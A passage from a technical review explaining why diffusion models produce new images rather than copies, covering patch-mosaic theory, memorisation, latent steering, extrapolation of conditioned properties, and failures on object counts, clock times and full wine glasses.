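Nearly every image that a diffusion model generates from an ordinary random code is absent from its training sample, even though a model with the lowest possible training loss would produce only copies. As the physicist Giulio Biroli says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." New images therefore come from an imperfect fit, but this doesn't explain why the imperfection produces sensible pictures instead of noise.

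### The perfect score

Let y be a training image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Any of the N training images could have produced y, so the best estimate of the score at y is a weighted average over all of them:

s(y) = (1/σ²) · [w₁(x₁ − y) + w₂(x₂ − y) + … + w_N(x_N − y)],

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The weight wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of training image i. Each term pulls y towards one training image, and nearer images have more weight. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which changes the formula slightly but not the argument.

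Suppose the training sample consists of the two numbers −1 and 1. Their weighted average is then tanh(y/σ²), so the score is

s(y) = [tanh(y/σ²) − y] / σ².

As the noise level falls, the sampler moves y towards this average. At y = 0.3, the average is 0.07 when σ = 2, 0.29 when σ = 1, 0.83 when σ = 0.5, and within a millionth of 1 when σ = 0.2. As y gets closer to 1, the weight of 1 also increases, which moves the average even closer to 1. A deterministic sampler therefore sends every positive code to 1 and every negative code to −1, and never produces 0.5.

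Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, placed training points evenly around a circle. At high noise, the perfect score points towards the average of all the points, which is the empty centre of the circle. At intermediate noise, it points towards the circle itself, and at low noise towards the nearest training point. A model that learned the score accurately at high and intermediate noise but blurred it at low noise could produce new points on the circle.

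Not every error has this effect. Kaiser and Kollmann imitated an imperfect network by replacing each training point with a small Gaussian cloud. In the example with two numbers, this error would scatter the outputs around −1 and 1, and for photographs it would give training images with added noise. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) distinguish novelty, which means that the outputs are not copies, from fidelity, which means that they follow the true distribution. An explanation of new images has to account for both, because pure static would fully satisfy the first requirement alone and copied photographs would largely satisfy only the second.

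### Locality and translation equivariance

The most detailed explanation so far concerns convolutional networks. These networks compute each output pixel from a limited window of the input, a property called locality. They are also translation equivariant, meaning that they apply the same calculation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) calculated the best score a network with these properties could learn.

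With equivariance alone, the best score has the same form as before, but the training sample now includes every shifted copy of every image. The sampler can therefore produce only shifted copies of training images.

Locality has a much larger effect. If the network computes the score at pixel k from only a small patch around k, the weights can depend only on that patch. The best score at pixel k is

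s_k(y) = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ wᵢ(patch of y around k) · (xᵢ,ₖ − y_k),

where xᵢ,ₖ is the value of pixel k in training image i. The weight compares the patch of y with the patch in the same place in image i. As the noise falls, one training image comes to dominate at each pixel, as before, but it can be a different image in different places. The top left of the picture may settle on one photograph and the bottom right on another.

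With both properties, the sum runs over patches from every position in every training image, so a piece of sky from the top of one photograph can appear at the bottom of the new picture. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They proved that, if sampling converges, every pixel ends with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings in the finished picture.

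The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The theorem requires each pixel to be black or white and to match the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it. A black blob of 12 pixels on a white background (a 4 by 4 square without its corners) meets this condition. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has room for 36 such blobs with gaps between them. Each blob can be present or absent, so this arrangement alone gives 2³⁶ pictures, about 69 billion, from two training images.

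Realistic images need some agreement between distant parts, and the sampler provides it in two ways. First, Kamb and Ganguli found that the window trained networks use is large at the start of sampling and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end, so large patches set the layout before small ones fill in the detail. Second, information travels further than one patch over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, found that the statistical dependence between distant pixels grows early in sampling much as a simple equation for Brownian motion predicts.

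The edges of the image also provide information about position. Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, so a patch that contains some of these zeros must be near an edge and can match only training patches that overlap the padding in the same way. When Kamb and Ganguli instead wrapped each image around so that it had no edges, a model trained on MNIST produced images that looked more like a texture than separate digits.

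### How well the theory predicts real networks

The theory predicts the individual images that a trained network produces. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same initial noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the outputs pixel by pixel. They tested ResNet and U-Net architectures on four small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the celebrity faces of CelebA). They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for.

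The paper's summary gives a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each dataset. Its detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96, with 0.90 for both architectures on CIFAR-10. The perfect score predicted the same networks' outputs far less accurately. The match involves some fitting, because the experimenters set the patch size at each noise level to suit the trained networks. But a few patch sizes could not encode thousands of pictures, so the agreement is strong evidence for the mechanism.

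The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in sampling, the formula uses a window of less than five pixels, so the calculation for one leg does not depend on how many other legs there are. Each patch is a plausible piece of clothing, but the garment as a whole has the wrong number of parts. Extra fingers in AI-generated pictures may have the same cause.

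For one result, on the CelebA faces, the theory's formula matched the U-Net's outputs better when it was modified to take patches only from the same position in each training image. The U-Net's window can cover the whole image, so the network can infer where each pixel is. Position is useful to learn here because eyes and mouths are in similar places in all these photographs.

Most current image generators also use self-attention, which breaks locality by letting distant parts of the image affect each other directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with 100 images from a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77. The perfect score reached 0.48 on the same images, so a moderate r² is possible even between quite different pictures. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the predicted mosaic, often by separating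 it from a smoother background. *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. Its calculation suggests that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and tests on a dataset built for the purpose confirmed this. No comparable theory exists yet for large text-to-image models, which combine many attention layers with a compressed image space.

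### Mosaics of discrete values

The theory has since spread to a different kind of diffusion model. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each pixel takes one of K values. In the main version, noise leaves a pixel alone with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a value drawn at random. They found that a perfect fit again leads to copies. With locality and equivariance, the best prediction is again a weighted average over training patches, where a patch that differs from the noisy one in h pixels has a weight proportional to

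exp(−βh), with β = log(1 + αK/(1 − α)).

With black and white pixels and α = 0.5, each mismatched pixel divides a patch's weight by 3. When α rises to 0.9, each mismatch divides it by 19, so the closest patches soon have most of the weight.

Trained convolutional networks agreed closely with the formula for small patches and less well for large ones. On CIFAR-10 with eight values per pixel, the network and the formula chose the same most likely value 92 percent of the time for patches of 3 by 3 pixels, but only 82 percent for 7 by 7. This is probably because the training images contain a much smaller share of the possible large patches. The 5,000 training images contain roughly 5 million patches of either size, while about 134 million 3 by 3 patches and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ 7 by 7 patches are possible. Most large patches therefore have no close match in the training images, and the network has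 to choose a value in some other way. Agreement improved with more training images.

In masked diffusion, another version of the method, noise hides pixels instead of changing their values. The perfect local prediction uses only training patches that match every visible pixel, so it is undefined when no patch matches. Trained networks still make sensible predictions in that case. Bechara and colleagues described this by allowing inexact matches, using a parameter β, fitted to each network, to set the tolerance for mismatches. For 7 by 7 patches with eight values, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the formula and the network from 3.37 to 0.19. Because β is fitted, the result measures how tolerant the networks are of mismatches but does not explain why they are tolerant.

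### Whether the network or the data makes the difference

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional architecture. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They showed that the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, also relies mainly on nearby pixels. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so they are the most useful for removing noise. On specialised datasets with other correlations, the pattern of useful pixels was very different. They argue that the architecture mainly captures patterns already in the data.

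Whether a model produces new images also depends on its architecture, not only on its training data. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) compares several U-Nets trained on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and given the same initial noise. The standard network has three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the window of input that affects each output pixel. It produced fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied the training faces, and with two, it produced badly distorted faces. Networks with fewer channels or with wrapped edges had the same window as the standard one but gave different, worse results.

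Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, in which every pixel can affect every other. The network with 1,000 numbers in its hidden layer copied its 1,000 training faces, while those with 500 or 100 produced new images with less detail. Locality is therefore only one of the limits that can prevent a perfect fit. A good generator needs a limit that suits the data, and locality suits photographs well because nearby pixels are the most informative.

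### Outside the region that training covers

These accounts ask how a network falls short of the perfect score. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* asks where it does so. Training corrects the network only inside the thin shells of noisy images around the training images. For a noisy image z at noise level t, the paper measures the distance to training image i as

rᵢ = ‖z − α_t xᵢ‖ / (σ_t √d),

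where α_t is the factor that shrinks the image, σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of coordinates. Inside the shell of image i, this ratio is close to 1. In sampling runs of SiT-XL, a large model trained on ImageNet, even the ratio closest to 1 rose quickly above 1, so the runs were soon further from every training image than noise alone would put them.

Inside the shells, SiT-XL learned the perfect score almost exactly. The experimenters added noise to training images and had the model remove it. When the noise level t was below 0.8, on a scale where t = 1 is pure noise, the model returned the original photograph. The same model can therefore reproduce its training images or generate new ones, depending on where it starts. Across four model sizes, larger models were closer to the perfect score inside the shells and further from it outside.

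Any run that ends in a new image has to leave the shells, so measuring r does not by itself show that leaving them causes novelty. Suppose the final image differs from the nearest training image by about 1 per coordinate, and noising mixes image and noise in the proportions 1 − t and t. Then a noisy version of the new image has a ratio of √(1 + (1 − t)²/t²), which is 1.03 at t = 0.8 and 1.41 at t = 0.5. If the image has 4,096 coordinates, the shells are only about 1 percent thick, so even a ratio of 1.03 puts the noisy image outside them.

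A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Researchers trained models to match the perfect score function for a small set of ImageNet pictures. When the inputs were noisy versions of only those pictures, as in ordinary training, the models produced new images. In other runs, the researchers added noisy versions of many other ImageNet pictures to the inputs, but the training target still pointed towards the small set. The more of these inputs the models received, the more often they copied the small set, whichever architecture the researchers used.

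This result limits how much the architecture can explain. A network restricted to small patches could not have learned to copy whole pictures, however many inputs it received. The networks in the experiment evidently could come close to the perfect score, but ordinary training did not require them to do so in most of image space. The new images came from how the networks behaved in regions where training had never corrected them.

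Architecture still affects what the network does outside the shells. Among networks with the same error inside the shells, those with more convolutional layers produced better images. So did those trained with REPA, a method that aligns a network's internal features with those of an image-recognition network. REPA hardly changed the score inside the shells but changed it considerably outside. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* does not explain how the network arrives at a good score outside the shells, which is the part of the problem that matters most for fidelity.

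### When models copy

Whether a model copies its training images depends heavily on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA face images. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The models produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. They began producing copies after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768.

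The delay remained when every training step used the whole sample, so it doesn't depend only on how often the network processes each picture. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the perfect score, which has a smooth part that resembles the score of the true distribution and a jagged part that depends on the particular images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more images. If the sample is large enough relative to the network's capacity, the network can't learn the jagged part at all.

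Marion and Wu think this largely answers the question for large models, which stop training long before copying would begin. They consider it much less clear what a model learns before that point. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, standard measures of image quality did not help detect copies. The Fréchet Inception distance from the generated images to the training images stayed almost equal to the distance to unseen test images, even as the model went from producing new pictures to producing copies, so a good score on such a measure is not evidence of novelty.

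A single model can copy some training images and also produce new ones. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, analysed an idealised model that fits its training set perfectly at a fixed noise level. If p is the probability that a random image from the training distribution falls within a certain distance of a given point, a training set of N images has on average N · p images within that distance. When this number is far below 1, the model's probability density near the point consists of isolated peaks at single training images, and the model copies them. When it is large, many training images contribute to the density, which is smooth.

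Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA agreed with the direction of this result, but the change was gradual rather than sudden as in the theory. The models produced more copies of training images that were far from their neighbours. CIFAR-10 models copied trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships, whose plain blue backgrounds make them more alike, and CelebA models copied people in hats more than people without. Rare kinds of image are the obvious place to explore for something new, but with limited data they are also where a model is most likely to return a training photograph.

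Repeated images are an exception to the rule that models rarely copy training images from crowded regions. Many copies of one photograph crowd the region around it but give the model no different images to blend with it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 models whose training sample included some pictures up to 800 times. The models reproduced these pictures, while their other outputs remained good. Bonnaire and colleagues' test would miss such copies unless someone first removed the duplicates, because the nearest and second nearest training images would be identical.

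Counting copies also misses weaker forms of dependence, because a model can favour its training images without reproducing any one of them. Kaiser and Kollmann took partly denoised images from sampling runs and compared the model's predictions from them with training images and with unseen images of the same class. As training continued, the predictions became closer to the training images relative to the unseen ones, although their similarity to the unseen images did not fall.

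### What kind of novelty a mosaic has

A patch mosaic is almost never in the training sample, and it usually lies outside the sample's convex hull. In the example with one black and one white image, every weighted average is a uniform grey, so the spotted pictures lie outside even the affine hull. Ord's flat definition would therefore count them as hyperpolation, although a model can produce them using a window of only 3 by 3 pixels.

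The two images are not enough to determine whether the spotted pictures also lie outside the training distribution, because a finite sample does not determine the distribution's support. If the two images are close-up photographs of Dalmatians, for example, we should expect spots. Similarly, a new face from a model trained on CelebA could easily have been in the training sample, and generators are meant to produce such faces.

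Errors are often further from the training distribution than successes. Trousers with three legs are off the manifold of ordinary clothing photographs and have more legs than any trousers in the training data. The method that produces them requires only that each patch resemble some training patch, so it cannot select useful departures from the data over useless ones.

Under the theorem, every pixel of a finished mosaic has a value from the training images, so a strictly local model that fits its patches perfectly can't introduce a colour that those images lack. When sampling runs until no noise remains, the set of images it can produce is finite, though it can be vastly larger than the training set. The latent code determines which patches appear and where, so a search through the latent space can find arrangements that nobody has seen, but only of patches from the training images.

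## Pushing one property past its training range

A generative model can make new images by rearranging patches of its training images, but users often want to control a specific property, such as making an object larger than any in the training images. Researchers have tried to control single properties by changing the latent code of a trained GAN, and by training diffusion models that take the desired value as a separate input. With both methods, the variety of the training data limits how far a property can be changed.

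### Learning a direction in latent space

In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola looked for directions in latent space that imitate camera movements and colour changes. Each direction is a vector w. If w represents zooming, adding αw to any latent code should zoom the image by an amount that depends on α.

Learning the vector requires no labelled data, because ordinary image editing can supply the target. The program generates an image G(z), crops and enlarges it to get edit(G(z), α), and adjusts w until the generator's output from the moved code resembles the edited image:

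w* = the w that minimises the average of ‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖² over random z and α.

The generator's weights do not change. Most of the experiments used BigGAN, with one direction learned for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from 20,000 random codes. Shifting or shrinking an image leaves part of the frame empty, so the error covers only the pixels that the edit defines, and the generator has to fill in the rest. Moving a daisy down made sky appear above it, and moving it up made grass fill the space below.

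As α increased, the image either stopped changing or became unrealistic. A Persian cat could be enlarged only up to a point, and a pizza did not rotate at all. Quality fell sharply when vertical shifts exceeded 150 pixels, and fell when the zoom exceeded a factor of eight. Across classes, the most common position of the main object could move from the middle of the frame to between 30 and 70 percent of the frame's width or height.

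A long straight step usually lengthens the code, which moves it off the shell where Gaussian codes lie. This could explain some of the loss of realism, but probably not all of it. Jahanian and colleagues also trained a small network that chose a new direction at every step and then rescaled the code. Its curved paths came closer to the requested zoom than the straight ones, but the images were less realistic.

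The limits varied from class to class. The same direction turned a jellyfish red but left a goldfinch yellow, and it recoloured sports cars but not fire engines. To test whether variety in the training data explained this, the experimenters measured the standard deviation of each property in the training images for 100 classes and compared it with the distance between the average generated images after a large move in each direction.

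| Property | Correlation, straight paths | Correlation, curved paths |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Size (zoom) | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The size of generated robins hardly changed, while the size of generated laptops changed a great deal. Photographs show robins at similar sizes but laptops at many. Judging by the correlations, though, variety in the training data accounts for only 8 to 36 percent of the differences between classes in how much the generated images changed.

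The correlation also does not show whether steering went beyond the training data. Steering clearly made rare values common, but if ImageNet contains both tiny and frame-filling laptops, the average size can change a lot without any laptop becoming larger than the largest one in the training images.

### Green faces

StyleGAN allowed larger changes in colour. Moving along a direction learned for recolouring turned faces green without changing the rest of the picture, although the training photographs contained no naturally green faces. In BigGAN, changing the colour often changed the content too, for example by turning a dormant volcano into an active one.

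The green faces show that steering can take at least one property, the colour of a face, outside its training range. The same may not be possible for every property, because StyleGAN distorted the shapes of objects when the experimenters zoomed or shifted the image. StyleGAN evidently represents colour separately from shape, so a green face may just combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the method succeeded.

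In this case, the experimenters added the direction to StyleGAN's intermediate code, which the model computes from the latent code z, rather than to z itself. These computed codes fill only part of the intermediate space, so a long enough move can reach a point that no z produces. The resulting image may therefore lie outside the set of images reachable from z.

Large moves in this intermediate space often spoil the image. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (Harada, Aihara and Sakai, 2023) proposes limiting each step according to the Jacobian of the conversion from z. The step can be long in directions the conversion stretches but must be short in directions it compresses. The method then converts the step back into a change in z, so the image always has a latent code. In tests on generators of faces, butterflies and paintings, images stayed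 realistic through 500 large moves in a row. But the method keeps the search inside the region that training covered, so it also blocks moves toward something new outside that region.

### Widening the training range

Jahanian and colleagues tested the role of the training data more directly with a DCGAN trained on MNIST digits. They trained one version on the ordinary digits and another on digits they had zoomed, shifted or rotated. In the ordinary version, large moves made the digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another. The version trained on edited images kept the digits intact and matched the target edits more closely. For a third version, they trained the generator and the direction together on the edited images, and it matched the target edits best.

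This experiment shows that the limits depend on the training data. But once the training images include enlarged digits, generating an enlarged digit no longer pushes size past its training range. The method also failed on CIFAR-10, where none of the three versions produced realistic edits and joint training did worst.

### Models trained on known values

When a model is trained on photographs, it is hard to tell whether a steered image is outside the training range. The circle-drawing models of Sethi and colleagues avoid this problem. They are part of the Visual Generative Lab, a framework that trains diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple objects whose size, position, rotation, number, colour and shape are known.

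The standard model is a transformer with 22 million parameters. It splits a 64-by-64-pixel image into 1,024 patches, called tokens, and processes them together with an extra token that represents the requested value. Each model was trained on 10,000 images in which one numerical property varied. The experimenters then requested values inside and outside the training range, generated 20 images per value, and measured the results with simple image-processing rules.

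A circle counted as the right size if the area it shared with the ideal circle was at least 90 percent of the total area the two covered, which allows an error of about 5 percent in the radius. The position had to be within 2 pixels, the direction of an arrow within 5 degrees, and the number of circles exactly right. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, or ten for rotation.

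| Property | Training range | New values outside it | Training values | New values inside the range | New values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | about 5 or 6 pixels further out | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
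| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100% | – | 52.5% |

The models did more than repeat the nearest training value, which would have scored 7 percent for size, 11 percent for rotation and zero for the other two. But the averages depend on how far outside the range the experimenters tested. For size, all three models usually succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels, and all failed at 27 and above, where the circles began to look square. For position, accuracy fell from 49 percent at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11 percent at 5.8 pixels. Circles that should have been further out often landed too close to the centre.

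The size limit moved with the training range. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 pixels succeeded at radii from 5 to 18, while one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. The edge of the canvas therefore cannot explain why the standard model failed at 27.

Results for the number of circles varied widely between runs. One of the three models failed on every new number except zero. The task was also unusually easy, because the circles were small and always lay on a regular grid. With larger circles at random positions and a shorter training run, the model drew the right number only 55 percent of the time, even for numbers in its training data.

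### Ten rotation models

The ten rotation models differed only in their random seed, and all were almost equally accurate inside the training range. Outside it, four had an average error below 2 degrees, three had errors between 8 and 15 degrees, and three had errors between 43 and 59 degrees, so accuracy inside the range did not predict which models would fail outside it. Near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range, the worst models drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

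Rotation is also a special case because angles form a circle. The training data leave a 90-degree gap, and every angle in the gap has training angles on both sides, so one could reasonably call this task interpolation. But the network receives each angle as its sine and cosine. No training angle has a cosine above 0.71, while the cosine of 0° is 1, so 0° lies outside the training data in these coordinates.

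The spacing of the training angles also mattered. A model trained on angles 30 degrees apart, again starting from 45 degrees, got only 15 percent of the new angles right.

### More data, larger models and other designs

Adding more images of the same values did not help. Sethi and colleagues increased the training sample from 10,000 to 80,000 images but kept the number of training steps about the same. On a slightly easier set of new values, accuracy went from 78 to 80 percent for size, from 68 to 74 percent for position, from 81 to 64 percent for rotation and from 15 to 13 percent for number. All changes were within normal variation between runs. A model with 14 times as many parameters did better on average for position and number, but slightly worse for size and rotation.

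How the model received the requested value made a much larger difference. The standard model passed the number through a learned linear layer, which preserves the order of the values. Encoding the number as sine waves of many frequencies instead, a common method in transformers, reduced accuracy on new sizes outside the training range from 51.5 to 7.1 percent. Another test replaced the number with a CLIP-encoded sentence that stated it. This model still drew every training size correctly, but it scored only 13 percent on new sizes inside the range and zero outside it. It had apparently learned which size each sentence described, but not that the sentences formed a scale.

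Models that worked on pixels also did better than models that worked on compressed images, which most text-to-image systems use. Outside the training range, the pixel model's accuracy was 51.5 percent for size, 29.7 percent for position and 68.0 percent for rotation, compared with 7.1, 0 and 21.2 percent for the compressed model. However, the compressed model had only 16 tokens per image, compared with 1,024 for the pixel model. A compressed model with 64 tokens reached 36 percent for size but did not improve on rotation. At a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, another compressed model with 64 tokens did about as well as the pixel models on size and position. Much of compression's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from having too few tokens, although these last results come from single training runs.

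No design was best for every property. A convolutional U-Net got 80 percent of the new numbers right, the highest score in the comparison, but only 11 percent of the new angles, the same score as repeating the nearest training value would get.

### Combining properties

The Visual Generative Lab also tested new combinations of familiar values. Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations. With about 15,000 training images in total, models trained on 8 of the combinations got both shape and colour right in 38 percent of images of the others. This rose to 90 percent with training on 16 combinations and 100 percent with 24. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results.

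The number of colours paired with each shape seems to matter most. Accuracy on new combinations was about 40 percent when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, and always 100 percent with six or more. Varied pairings probably teach the network that colour and shape are independent, whereas with only a few, it can treat each pairing as a separate kind of object.

Results for most other pairs of properties also improved as the training data covered more combinations. The exception was shape with number, where even the broadest training gave the right shape in only 10 percent of images. In most images, neighbouring objects had merged.

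Moving one property out of range could also damage another. In models that controlled both position and size, a position outside the range reduced accuracy for familiar sizes from nearly 100 to 9 percent. In a model that controlled four properties, a position outside the range reduced accuracy for shape from 100 to 32 percent but left colour unaffected. When size was outside the range, the other properties stayed correct.

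### What the two methods test

Latent steering and the Visual Generative Lab change different inputs. Jahanian and colleagues moved the latent code of a fixed generator to search the images it can produce for one with a more extreme property. Their results show how far simple paths through latent space can go before the image stops changing or deteriorates.

Sethi and colleagues changed the requested radius or angle, a conditioning input like a prompt or class label, and drew the noise at random rather than searching the latent space. Each requested value in effect gives a different generator, so their results show whether the network has learned a rule that still holds for values it never received in training.

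A failure in the Visual Generative Lab therefore shows only that the model rarely produces the right picture from ordinary noise. If a model draws a misshapen circle when the requested radius is 30, a latent code made of unusual starting noise might still produce a perfect one. The theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab suggests that such codes often exist for deterministic samplers.

### Exact numbers of objects

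Text prompts are also a conditioning input, and image generators have failed for years on some simple ones. The best-known examples are prompts for an exact number of objects, a clock showing an unusual time, or a wine glass filled to the brim. These prompts don't test extrapolation cleanly, because the requested values are probably rare in the training data but not outside its range. Photographs of 25 desks or of a clock at 2:35 certainly exist.

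*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems with requests for up to 100 objects. The score is 1 for the exact number and falls in proportion to the error, so drawing 40 of 50 objects would give about 0.8. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 for requests of 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. The commercial images were made between January 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI's came from the older DALL-E 3, so the results do not describe the newest models. Above 50 objects, even people often disagreed about how many there were.

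Crowding may explain part of the decline. If a generator places n objects independently in M possible positions and objects in the same position merge, about n(n − 1)/(2M) objects disappear. With 200 positions, the average loss is 0.2 objects out of 10, but nearly 6 out of 50. Arranging the objects in a grid prevents merging, and prompts for a grid scored higher (0.45) than prompts for a natural scene (0.31) or a random layout (0.32). But merging cannot explain why a model sometimes draws too many objects.

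A model that rarely produces the exact number of objects requested may be ignoring the number or following it approximately. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested which was true of five open models by keeping the starting noise fixed and changing only the number in the prompt. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the models were exactly right in 0 to 21 percent of images. Among pairs of images with different object counts, a model that ignored the number would produce more objects for the larger request about 50 percent of the time. For requests between 12 and 25, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so 57 percent of the time and FLUX.1-dev 47 percent, so they had practically stopped following the number. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image, at 73 and 78 percent, still followed it loosely.

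In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, asking for 25 objects instead of 12 kept the general layout. The number of objects in the image changed about as much as it would with new noise, and in no consistent direction. The requested number still had no clear effect after the model was fine-tuned on pictures of crowds with known counts.

Changing the starting noise worked much better. When Yue and Vance started from a noisy picture of a grid with the right number of objects, the model drew that number in 59 percent of images, compared with 4 percent from the prompt alone. The model could therefore produce many of the requested pictures, but the prompt alone rarely led it to the right part of latent space. Yue and Vance had to supply the layout, much as researchers in the inversion studies had to supply pictures of the target subject.

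Size is even harder to control with words. Sethi and colleagues asked eight older or smaller text-to-image models for a red circle with a diameter between 10 and 90 percent of the image's width. None matched the requested size better than chance. Asking for a diameter 10 percentage points larger increased it by less than one point on average. Similarly, in their test with CLIP sentences, the model did not learn that the sentences formed a scale.

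### Clock times

Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and image generators tend to do the same. In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 (*It's Always 10:10*). All three clocks were correct in 34 percent of the images. Describing each hand's position in words did not help (30 percent), but attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised the figure to 75 percent.

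The models behind this average performed very differently. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst were right every time, while 11 of the 20 models did not get all three clocks right in any of their nine images. Two of these 11, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite, got all nine images right when given the drawing. They could evidently draw the times but could not convert the words into hand angles. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10. The drawing may also have helped by making the dials simpler, since some models copied its plain style.

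Newer models may get perfect scores because they generalise better or because they trained on more pictures of clocks. The scores alone cannot show which, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Cazzaniga changed only the prompts and did not test where the preference for 10:10 comes from.

A controlled experiment on an older model shows that training on more clock pictures is not always enough. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 pictures of clocks covering 712 of the 720 possible times. When the model received the time as text, it placed both hands within 6 degrees of the right position in less than 1 percent of images, compared with about 0.1 percent for hands placed at random. When it received the sines and cosines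 of the two hands' angles, accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on who or what read the clocks.

Güzelant and colleagues attribute the gain to the new form of input, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Their method also gave the network each hand's location in the picture during training. Without this information, accuracy fell to about 10 percent. The text version was also only lightly fine-tuned, with its text encoder fixed, so full training on better captions might have worked. GPT 2.5 can set clocks correctly from text alone.

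The clock model did not have to extrapolate either, because its training pictures covered nearly every time. The same method, trained on angles 5 degrees apart, learned to show fractions of round objects, such as three quarters of a pizza. It scored 85 percent on fractions between the training values, which is interpolation as Sethi and colleagues use the term.

### Full wine glasses

The evidence on wine glasses is mostly anecdotal. Photographs usually show red wine filling about half the glass, and generators have often drawn it that way even when the prompt asked for a full one. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) lists many similar prompts on which commercial generators failed, such as a full milk carton and a glass filled with orange juice. It recommends better training and more precise captions for the training images.

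The word "full" is also ambiguous. In *Follow Up*, a user of Google's Nano Banana 2 describes asking for a full glass of wine and getting one with some space below the brim, which most restaurants would call full. This result matches the usual meaning of the word, so it doesn't necessarily show a failure to generalise.

Developers can also train a model specifically to draw full wine glasses. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* describes doing this with feedback on the generated images. Such a model's success is not evidence of extrapolation, and a user who saw only the finished picture could not tell whether the model had been trained this way. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with pictures of full glasses and one without, and compare their results on the same prompt.

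## Combining known elements in ways the training data lacks

If a model trained on red balls and blue cubes has to draw a red cube, its training images show both elements, and only the combination is new. This differs from drawing a circle larger than any in the training data, where the size itself is new. If the elements vary independently, the distribution of images with the new combination follows mathematically from distributions that the training data do cover. Combining known elements is therefore the most promising way for a generative model to go beyond its training data.

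The potential gain is large. Ten properties with ten values each give ten billion combinations, but 91 distributions are enough to determine them all. One covers a base case, and the other 90 each change one property to one of its nine other values.

### Composition by adding scores

Let P₀ be a distribution of pictures of empty rooms, P₁ of rooms with a couch and P₂ of rooms with a painting. Suppose that the couch affects only region A of the picture, the painting affects only region B, and the two regions and the rest, C, are independent. Then

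P₀(x) = P₀(A) · P₀(B) · P₀(C),
P₁(x) = P₁(A) · P₀(B) · P₀(C),
P₂(x) = P₀(A) · P₂(B) · P₀(C).

Multiplying P₁ by P₂ and dividing by P₀ leaves P₁(A) · P₂(B) · P₀(C), which is the distribution of rooms with both objects. In general,

P(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x).

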